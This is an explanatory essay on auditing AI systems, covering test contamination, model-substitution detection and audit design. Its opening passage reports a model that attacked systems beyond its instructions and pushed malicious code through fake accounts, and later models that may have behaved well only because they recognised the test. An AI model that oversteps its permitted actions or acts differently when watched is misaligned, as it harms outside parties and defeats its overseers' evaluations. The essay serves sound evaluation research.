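Better training may have made the later models more careful about other people's systems. In their reasoning, they mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope, which fits this explanation. Or they may have behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. The experiments by OpenAI and Apollo make that plausible, and Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 generally did not attack when it suspected an alignment test. This awareness could also be a side effect of training. Training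 a model to think harder about whether an action is acceptable might lead it to consider why it is in such a situation, without this affecting what it does.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), no model was more aggressive than Mythos 5 in either Anthropic's or AISI's tests. The two organisations disagree about why its successors behaved better. Improved training could be the reason, or the models may have recognised the evaluation. AISI says it cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows what it changed in training, but those changes may not have fixed the fault they were meant to fix, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that they did. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

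A rough calculation makes the strongest version of the awareness reading look demanding. Suppose training improved nothing, so that Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 (60%) whenever it failed to recognise the test, and never when it did. To get an overall rate of 0.3%, it could have failed to recognise the test in only 0.5% of runs:

0.3% ÷ 60% = 0.5%

The model would have had to recognise the other 99.5% of runs as tests, aloud or silently. That is possible in a set of similar simulated challenges, but much less recognition is needed if both explanations are partly true. If training had cut the rate in unrecognised tests to 6%, recognition in 95% of runs would be enough. A careful auditor would still want to know about that 6%, because real work contains far fewer signs of a test.

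Comparing runs in which a later model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would help only a little, since the model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition and replaying the same scenarios. If the attacks returned, awareness of the test had been holding them back. Researchers could also tell Mythos 5 that it was in an alignment evaluation. A sharp fall in its attack rate would show that awareness alone can produce good behaviour, though not that it did so in the later models. If the later models also overstepped their instructions less often in real work, that would be the most direct evidence that they had improved.

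### More realistic tests

A model cannot adjust its behaviour to a test that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* therefore lists more realistic test environments among the remedies, along with suppressing models' awareness of being tested and limiting what they learn about evaluations in training.

Realistic tests are hard to build for capable models. In an experiment summarised in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

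Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given its agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring. These precautions seem right, but they may give a model more clues that it is being tested. Replaying records of real work against simulated tools is a reasonable compromise, because the material is real until the simulation takes over.

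Even a perfectly realistic setting would not have prevented Mythos 5's mistake, because the maintainer and the internet connection were real and the model still described them as part of the exercise.

### Companies that prepare for the test

Volkswagen used software that detected emissions tests so that its diesel cars could pass them without complying with the rule the tests were meant to enforce. An AI company can get a similar result without such software if it knows the test questions in advance.

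Sometimes this happens by accident. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser and co-authors, recalls that OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into the training data. The developers of Llama 2 found similar contamination. These are old models, but the effect on a score is the same for any model. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly and 70% of the rest:

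0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%

The auditor would report 79% for a model that gets 70% on questions it hasn't seen.

Deliberate tuning is harder to judge, because a good company should fix the failures a test exposes. If an audit shows that the pharmacy's chatbot mishandles questions about children's doses, retraining it to handle them better helps customers. But correcting only its answers to the auditor's 50 questions raises the score without making the chatbot safer for most parents. An auditor can tell which happened by testing the chatbot on 50 new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the score holds up, that is good evidence of a real improvement.

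A company can also choose which version the auditor sees, as Meta did when it sent a customised Llama 4 variant to a public leaderboard.

### What a fixed set of answers can guarantee

A company might also show the auditor one model and replace it after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) works out how much an auditor can guarantee by asking questions in that case. The paper assumes that the auditor sees only the answers, and that the replacement must give the same answers to every question the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again.

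An auditor might test a lender that has 10,000 possible applicants, half in each of two groups. The auditor submits 500 from each group, and the lender's model approves 300 of each, or 60%. If the auditor chose the applicants at random, the result is good evidence about the model in service that day, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference between the groups.

The auditor can learn very little about a replacement model from these answers. A model that matches all 1,000 answers could still approve all the untested applicants in one group and none in the other. Approval rates would then be 96% and 6%, a gap of 90 points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points for any such replacement, the auditor would have to submit 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants.

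Choosing the questions cleverly helps only if the lender's models are simple. An auditor who knows that the lender approves everyone above a single income cut-off can work out nearly all the other decisions from a few questions near the cut-off. But if the lender's models can fit any pattern of approvals, the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the next. Godinot and colleagues prove that no way of choosing questions then gives a better guarantee than random sampling. In experiments with common types of model for tabular data, they found that types able to fit more patterns left more room to manipulate the audit.

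This result describes a worst case and doesn't show that companies behave this way. A lender that approved people so arbitrarily would probably lose money. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and differences between two groups. It doesn't cover chatbots, but modern language models are so flexible that there is little reason to expect auditing them to be easier. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. If the auditor had some way to detect a substituted model, it would not have to rely on the old answers alone.

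### The measurement trap

Gasser and co-authors think that replacing worn-out tests with better ones will never be enough. They start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools teach to the test, for example, and programmers paid by the line write long programs. They call this a measurement trap and argue that AI makes it worse, because developers build their work around benchmark scores and models can learn to satisfy a test without being told to.

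They accept that better tests are necessary, but they also want institutions to check regularly whether a test still measures what it is supposed to, to use several measures instead of a single score, and to let each test expire unless someone revalidates it. Institutions need evidence from real use to tell when a test has stopped working, but a March 2026 report they cite, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

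The essay goes too far when it describes models as adapting while evaluators are still testing them. A model can adjust within a conversation, as the BrowseComp case shows, but the weights of a fixed snapshot don't change during a test. The company can train on the results only if it learns the questions or the scores, and an auditor can withhold the questions.

Preparing a system for a test does harm only when the test differs from real use. If an auditor draws questions at random from real use and keeps them secret, a company can prepare only by making its system better at real use. Goodhart's law then has little effect, as long as neither the model nor the company can identify which questions come from the auditor.

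This reply works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If one customer question in 100,000 could lead to a fatal dose, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 97% chance of containing none. Auditors have to write their own tests for such dangers, and models can recognise those tests, and companies prepare for them, more easily. The essay's proposal to let tests expire makes most sense for these tests.

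## How to check that the served model is the audited one

If a company replaces its model after an audit, the auditor's results may describe a model no longer in use. Providers rarely publish a chain of custody for their models, so an outside auditor usually has to look for signs of a replacement in the model's answers.

The simplest checks are unreliable. An auditor can ask a model what it is, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports, from earlier work, that the auditor can't use the replies to tell apart sizes, versions or compressed copies of a model. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing need very many answers and still miss compression. Benchmark scores are too coarse, because a provider could send some of its traffic to another model without changing the score much.

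### Comparing two sets of answers

Comparing single answers can't show whether the served model is the audited one, because most models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor can instead test whether the served model and a trusted reference give the same distribution of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames this as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the reference distribution P and the served model's distribution Q are identical. The reference can be published weights that the auditor runs, or answers that the auditor saved earlier from the same API.

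The test has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from both sides, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
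5. Shuffle the labels to find out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance compares similarity within each set to similarity between them:

MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

In a simple example with one prompt and one-word answers, the similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference's four answers are "yes, yes, yes, no" and the served model's are "yes, no, no, no". Three of the six pairs within each set match, so both averages are 0.5. Six of the 16 pairs with one answer from each set match, so their average is 0.375.

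MMD = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

If one model had produced all eight answers, the choice of which four to label "reference" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to assign the labels, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, so the auditor has no reason to think that the models differ. With 40 answers in each set and the same proportions of yes and no, only about one assignment in 67,000 would give a distance that large, and the auditor could be confident that something had changed.

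In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, since both are accepted ways to run these models. One host's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

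A large distance between two endpoints doesn't necessarily mean that one gives worse answers. On a programming benchmark, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider might send only part of its traffic to a cheaper model, to save money or handle peak demand, which is much harder to detect than full substitution. If the substitute answers a share *s* of requests, the average answer moves only that share of the way towards the substitute's. Because the MMD is a squared distance, it falls to *s*² of its value under full substitution. At 10% substitution, it is only 1% of that value, which random variation can easily hide.

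Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test partly for this problem. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once and to a trusted local copy 100 times. The auditor then scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If the API's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.73. If the two models are the same, each rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If they bunch up near 1, the API's answers contain words that the local model would rarely produce.

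Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. On a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21, each using 100 API requests. The two tests performed almost equally on a 4-bit Llama (0.64 and 0.63). On 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, neither test detected the substitution much more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

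The rank test works on ordinary user questions and needs only one API answer to each, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the auditor's requests. But the auditor has to be able to run the claimed model, so an outsider can't use the test on a closed model such as Claude.

### Differences that honest providers introduce

A sensitive test is of little use if it also flags every harmless difference. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

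Hidden instructions cause the same problem. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% of which departed from the model's official chat format. The team then changed only the system message on five open-weight models, using a single space, a short standard sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so any finding that the model had changed was a false alarm. The MMD test gave a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8. The single space alone made the MMD test flag three of the five models.

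Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, of which 10 serve the wrong model and 40 serve the right one with an added system message. If the test flags all 10 but also two-thirds of the 40, about 27 of its 37 flags will be wrong. The auditor would be accusing far more honest providers than dishonest ones, and a provider that had swapped its model could plausibly say the test was wrong.

AgentProv avoids much of this by ignoring the wording of answers. It gives the model an everyday task, such as sending an email, along with several tools that would do the job equally well, and records which tool the model picks. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, apparently from training. With 20 tasks and 50 samples of each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and gave one false alarm in the 15 system-message tests. But these experiments mostly compared different models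 rather than compressed copies of the same one, so they don't show how well tool choices reveal compression. AgentProv also failed to flag GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o once the real model answered half of the requests.

Of nine commercial endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, the rank test accepted two, and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that a flag does not prove substitution or misconduct.

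Whether a hidden system message is harmless depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor is checking whether the weights are the same, the message doesn't matter. But a system prompt can greatly change how sycophantic a model is, so an auditor who had made a claim about sycophancy would want to know about it, and the MMD test's "false alarm" could be the most useful result.

### A list of acceptable differences

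*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method whose starting hypothesis allows for acceptable differences in how a model is run. The auditor tests whether an endpoint matches any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model, rather than a single reference. These configurations vary the randomness of word choice, penalties for repetition, the default system prompt and the numerical precision.

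The method relies on a difference in how the two kinds of change affect a batch of answers. A legitimate setting tends to make all the answers slightly more or less predictable, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor scores each answer under the claimed model:

z = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

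Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it is high for unlikely text. An answer's z is the number of standard deviations by which its surprisal exceeds the expected value. If similar answers have an expected surprisal of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a surprisal of 62 has a z of about 3.7. The auditor picks the single randomness setting that brings the batch's average z closest to zero, which removes most of the shift shared across the answers, and then counts the answers with a z above 3. The limit for this count is the highest that any legitimate configuration would normally produce, which was between five and eight answers out of 200 in the four set-ups tested.

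Mei and colleagues tested this method on 143,955 responses, including answers from 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and that they considered honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of these endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapting the older rank and MMD tests to tolerate the same legitimate configurations left them unable to detect any of the 10% substitutions on which the researchers compared the methods.

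The list has to be realistic. If it had left out the penalties for repetition, API-TAIL would have flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits in one set-up. But a longer list also allows more differences to pass. This one includes some compressed versions of the model, and endpoints serving 4-bit weights almost always passed when the answers were short. An auditor who thinks compression could change the audit's conclusion should take those versions off the list.

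API-TAIL was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. On short answers, it detected 10% substitution only 33% to 42% of the time. On long answers from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected substitution, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. This gap is serious for auditors because an honest provider is much more likely to mix two releases during an update than to serve another company's model. The false-alarm figure also assumes that the honest endpoints were classed correctly. Mei and colleagues relied on documentation and a short test of the endpoints' settings, and did not inspect the weights.

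### Token probabilities and replays

An auditor can learn more from the probabilities behind an answer than from the answer itself. In their hourly monitoring of commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues sent each one the single letter "x", asked for one token in return, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over several requests and shuffled the labels as in the MMD test.

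The method needs no copy of the weights, because an auditor can compare an endpoint's current readings with its earlier ones. If the auditor takes the first reading on the day of the audit, a later change is a reason to test again. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses only the first token of a reply, and considers a user with no special access.

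An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can also rerun a request and compare the answers. They may not match even if the model is the same, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with other users' requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose the most likely word every time. Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, but providers use many kinds of chip.

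DiFR allows for small numerical differences. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which is the number that determines every random choice. More than 98% of tokens then match when both run the model correctly. The auditor measures how far the remaining tokens are from what the trusted copy would have chosen. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit compression from correct serving almost perfectly. For open-weight models, auditors can already do this without the provider's help by switching off randomness in their requests.

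A replay also checks how the system picks words, which a comparison of weights does not. It could therefore have exposed the compiler bug that caused some of Claude's bad answers in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues cite that bug as a reason for such checks.

In some schemes, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. DiFR's version detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the model could produce that activity when processing the text, not that it wrote the text.

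### Hashes, sealed hardware and proofs

All these tests give statistical evidence, and a small enough change can escape them. Stronger guarantees need the provider's cooperation.

Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code that changes if even one bit of the contents changes, and keeps older versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall point out that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the served version is bit-for-bit the same. A developer could also publish a hash of secret weights, since nobody can work out the weights from the hash. But an outsider sees only the hash and has to trust that the host's servers are running the matching file.

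An auditor can use trusted hardware to check that the served model is the audited one. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The hardware computes a hash of what the provider loads into it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The auditor checks this signed statement, called an attestation, against the hash recorded during the audit. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack, rather than the provider's word. The attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area. Unless each answer comes with evidence that it was produced there, the provider could have sent the request to an ordinary server.

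Providers may not want to open their systems to this kind of checking. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a compromise for models that show users a summary of their reasoning. Before deployment, the auditor prepares a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries slightly favour a secret list of words. Later, the auditor counts those words in the published summaries, without access to the provider's servers. In experiments, the method reliably detected a change of model family or size. But if one model writes the summary and another writes the answer, the count is evidence only about the model that wrote the summary.

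A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets a customer check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret data behind it. A provider could use one to show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights private. The customer would not have to trust a chip maker, but someone would still have to establish that those weights are the ones the auditor tested.

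The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. An earlier system took 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

The auditor could request proofs for only a random sample of answers. If 10% of answers came from another model, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one that the provider could not prove. But at 803 seconds a token, proving 30 answers of 100 tokens each would still take about 28 days on the same equipment. Proofs would have to be much faster before anyone could use them routinely on large models.

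The cheaper methods are within reach of almost any auditor.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text answers and a reference to compare them with | Under $1 per audit |
| AgentProv | Tool choices and a reference | 1,000 requests, well under $1 |
| API-TAIL | Text answers and the claimed model's weights | Under $0.16 in API charges, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor |
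| Tracking token probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's cooperation | About 44 minutes of computing per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |

### The same weights in a different system

Even a perfect proof that the weights match would leave much of the deployed system unchecked. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If only the prompt had changed, a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. Such a check would also miss the content filters that Azure adds to OpenAI's models.

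Attestation could cover more than the weights if the provider also kept the system prompt, the filters and the routing software inside the sealed hardware. Every routine edit to a prompt would then change the hash, and the auditor would have to decide each time whether the old results still applied. The hash can't help with that decision, because correcting a spelling mistake changes it as completely as adding an instruction to stop referring patients to a doctor.

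Checking the server cannot detect a change in who uses the chatbot. The pharmacy could keep serving the weights, instructions and filters that the auditor tested, and start offering the chatbot to care homes. The auditor's 3,000 questions would still get safe answers, but staff looking after patients on six medicines would ask questions that the audit did not include.

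## How to design an audit around its assumptions

Before testing, the pharmacy's auditor could have guarded against the care-home problem by writing down whom the claim covered and what had to be true for the results to apply to them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require something similar of AI developers. Developers would publish and justify each assumption behind their safety evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. They argue that if an assumption cannot be justified, nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

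An auditor can use the same method on an ordinary product. Suppose a bank wants to advertise that an independent audit found its assistant accurate. The assistant answers customers' questions about fees, cards and payments.

### Writing the claim

"Accurate" is too vague to test, so the auditor and the bank agree on a narrower claim: when personal customers write in English in the mobile app, fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers are materially wrong. An answer is materially wrong if it would leave the customer with the wrong fee, deadline, balance or next step.

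They then list what the claim covers and what it leaves out. It leaves out the older version of the assistant on the bank's website, the voice version on its phone line and the tool that drafts replies for branch staff. Within the app, a cheaper model takes over when the main one is overloaded, and the claim has to cover both because customers can't tell which is answering. The claim also leaves out business customers, whose fees are different, and people writing in other languages, because the auditor has nobody to grade those answers.

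An auditor who wrote the claim after the test would be tempted to choose whichever product or group of customers had done best. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, the measures and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

### Listing the assumptions

The bank gives the auditor an API copy of the assistant. It has the same main model and instructions as the app, but none of the app's filters and no access to customers' accounts. The copy can answer thousands of questions overnight, whereas testing the app means setting up realistic accounts and typing in the questions. The auditor therefore plans to rely mostly on the copy, and writes down what would have to be true for its results to apply to the app.

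| Linking assumption | Evidence for it | What would show it false | What follows if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring script catches material errors | Staff regrade a random sample by hand | Staff find errors that the script passed | Correct the rate or grade by hand |
| The app is wrong as often as the API copy | Same main model and instructions | The same questions fail more often in one of them | Correct the estimate or test only the app |
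| The bank has listed every configuration in the app | Routing records | Records show an unlisted model or experiment | Test it, or exclude it from the claim |
| Test questions resemble customers' questions | Random sampling from recent conversations | Topics or lengths differ from the full records | Reweight the results or narrow the claim |
| Nothing relevant changed during the test | The bank's change log and identity checks | A logged change or a failed check | Separate the results by version |
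| The app treats the auditor like a customer | Test accounts look ordinary | Graded customer conversations show a different error rate | Rely on the customer conversations |

The model's developer can't supply most of this evidence, because it doesn't know the bank's customers or how the bank routes their questions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar division of work. Providers would supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limits, and the organisations that deploy it would have to justify applying that evidence to their own setting.

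A claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability would rest on different assumptions, which are harder to justify. Barnett and Thiergart's list includes the assumptions that evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. They think evaluators may be able to justify the last assumption when the concern is misuse by people, because evaluators can have better access than the public does, including to versions without safety training. They see no current way to justify it when the concern is a model acting on its own, since there is no human attacker to compare the evaluators' efforts with. They propose that regulators halt the development of high-risk systems if the assumptions behind their evaluations do not hold up. That would be excessive for a bank's assistant,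 where the usual remedy is to narrow the claim.

### Choosing what to test first

The auditor has limited time, so they should start with the assumptions that could change the conclusion. The API copy gave materially wrong answers to 100 of 10,000 questions, or 1.0%. That is one percentage point below the bank's limit, so the auditor can ask which assumption, if false, could raise the error rate by that much.

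The fallback model couldn't do so by itself if it handles only 0.5% of questions. Even if all its answers were wrong, the overall rate would rise only to about 1.5% by the traffic-share formula. But a difference between the API copy and the app could affect every answer, and the auditor has only weak evidence that the two behave the same. The auditor should therefore test that assumption first. Earlier comparisons of APIs and apps found differences in both directions, so the auditor can't assume that the app is better.

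### Taking questions from real customers

The comparison is only as good as the questions, so the auditor draws them at random from the bank's records instead of inventing them.

Similarly, as Cen and Alur explain, bias audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools must use historical data from real use unless there isn't enough of it, in which case auditors may use test data. But real data can be unrepresentative too. The rules let an employer leave out some periods as long as it discloses the choice. They also bar auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so people who did not report theirs are left out of the corresponding analysis.

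Privacy law limits what the auditor can see. Cen and Alur quote the EU's data protection regulation, which requires that data processing, including for audits, be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate". The bank could draw the sample on its own servers with code that the auditor has checked, and replace names and account numbers before the auditor reads anything. Someone also has to build test accounts that match the questions, because a question about a missing payment makes sense only if the account has a payment missing. If the bank drops such questions because they are awkward, the test becomes easier than real use.

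If removing the details would keep the auditor from answering the question properly, the auditor may need to read the original in a secure environment. Brundage and colleagues describe on-site work, monitored devices and "clean rooms", which companies already use to share confidential records during mergers.

Vadlamani and colleagues warn that large audits also need software to pick out the records within the audit's scope, which creates another source of error. Suppose the bank's filter discards 5% of relevant questions because they are garbled, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong. The sample would then miss failures equal to one percentage point of all answers, which is the entire margin between the API result and the bank's limit.

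### Correcting the stand-in with paired questions

To compare the API copy with the app, the auditor draws another 500 questions at random from the same records and puts each one to both. Eight get a materially wrong answer only in the app, and two only from the API copy. The other 490 get the same verdict from both, so they don't affect the difference. The auditor adds the average difference to the API result:

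app error rate = API error rate + (app-only errors − API-only errors) ÷ pairs

= 1.0% + (8 − 2) ÷ 500

= 1.0% + 1.2% = 2.2%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for it, the easier measurement is typically an AI judge's score, and the small paired set has more reliable labels. Roboticists use the same idea to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

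The uncertainty has two parts. The 10,000 API questions have a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points:

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0010

Each pair counts as +1 if only the app fails, −1 if only the API copy fails, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of their average is about 0.63 points:

√((10 ÷ 500 − 0.012²) ÷ 500) = 0.0063

The two samples are separate, so the auditor combines the standard errors by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root, which gives 0.64 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.25 points, so the app's error rate is probably between about 1% and 3.5%.

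The pairs account for nearly 98% of the variance, so increasing the API questions from 10,000 to 100,000 would shrink the margin only from 1.25 to 1.24 points. With 2,000 pairs that split in the same proportions, the margin would fall to about 0.65 points.

The auditor could have gotten almost the same result here without the API copy. Suppose three of the paired questions failed in both systems, which would match the API's 1.0% error rate. The app would then have failed on 11 of the 500 questions, which is also 2.2%, with a margin of 1.29 points.

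The method saves more work when the stand-in fails on the same cases as the product. *Sim2Val* (2025) used it on self-driving cars, comparing recorded drives with simulated versions of the same scenes. For one safety measure at road junctions, the correlation between the two was 0.995, and 138 real drives combined with simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. The correlation between the bank's app and its API copy is only about 0.4. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) refines the method by giving a weak stand-in less weight, but this would reduce the bank's margin only to about 1.2 points.

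Even the difference between the two systems is uncertain. If the app and the API copy were equally error-prone, ten disagreements would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. But this uncertainty doesn't justify going back to reporting 1.0%, because the narrow margin of error around that figure applies only to the API copy.

The auditor can also use the pairs to correct the scoring. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), an automatic scorer caught only 76% of the failures that people identified. If the bank's script misses the same errors in both systems, comparing its scores won't reveal them. But if people grade the app's answers in the paired set while the script grades the API copy's, the average difference in grades will include both the difference between the systems and the script's mistakes.

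### When the correction fails

The paired questions have to represent the questions that the claim covers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robots, draws all its test cases from one pool and picks the ones for real-world testing uniformly at random. Suppose 20% of the bank's questions depend on a customer's past transactions. The app's error rate is 5 points higher than the API copy's on those questions and 0.25 points higher on the rest, or 1.2 points higher on average. If the auditor left out the questions about transactions, the measured difference would be 0.25 points, and the corrected estimate of 1.25% would make the app seem well within the bank's limit.

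The auditor also has to fix the number of pairs in advance. Adding pairs until the result looks good, or choosing new questions because similar ones have just failed, makes the usual margin of error invalid. Some newer versions of the method allow for such choices, but they need different calculations. With only ten disagreements, the normal approximation behind the 1.25 points is rough. For small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

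Rare harms are a worse problem, because a random sample will probably miss them. If neither system tells a customer to send money to a fraudster in any of the 500 pairs, the correction for that harm is zero and so is its calculated standard error. The result looks exact, but 500 pairs without the harm rule out only rates above about 0.6%. If the auditor also writes questions to provoke such answers, the report should give those findings separately and not use them to estimate the rate for ordinary customers.

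### Wording the conclusion

The bank's marketing department might summarise the audit like this:

> Independent tests on more than 10,000 questions found that our AI assistant gives customers the right answer 99% of the time.

The auditor's evidence supports a narrower statement:

> We estimate that 2.2% of the assistant's answers in the mobile app were materially wrong (95% confidence interval about 1% to 3.5%). This estimate covers personal customers writing in English and the versions in service during our four-week test. We put 10,000 customer questions to an API copy, and another 500 to both the copy and the app. We cannot conclude that the error rate is below the bank's 2% limit. We did not test the website, phone line or staff tool, and the app sample was too small to rule out a serious error that occurs once in 200 answers.

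The 99% is a real result, but it applies to the API copy. The marketing version also extends it to every customer and product, and its present tense suggests that the figure will stay true.

Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions for audits of different depths. Their example for the lightest audits is that evaluators found no evidence of a particular ability in three weeks of testing through an API. A reader can tell how long the evaluators tested and what kind of access they had.

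The interval includes 2%, so the evidence doesn't show whether the app meets the limit. Whether the bank has passed therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption to test. If an auditor presumes that a tool is fair, no amount of data will produce statistically significant confirmation that it is.

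### Arguments that others can attack

The bank could set out its reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim would rest on smaller ones, such as "the test questions resemble customers' questions", and each smaller claim would rest on evidence. A critic could then challenge one step without disputing the whole report.

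*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this kind. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months.

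It was unclear which system the argument covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An evaluation of the bare model would be weaker evidence about a version with tools and access to Google's products.

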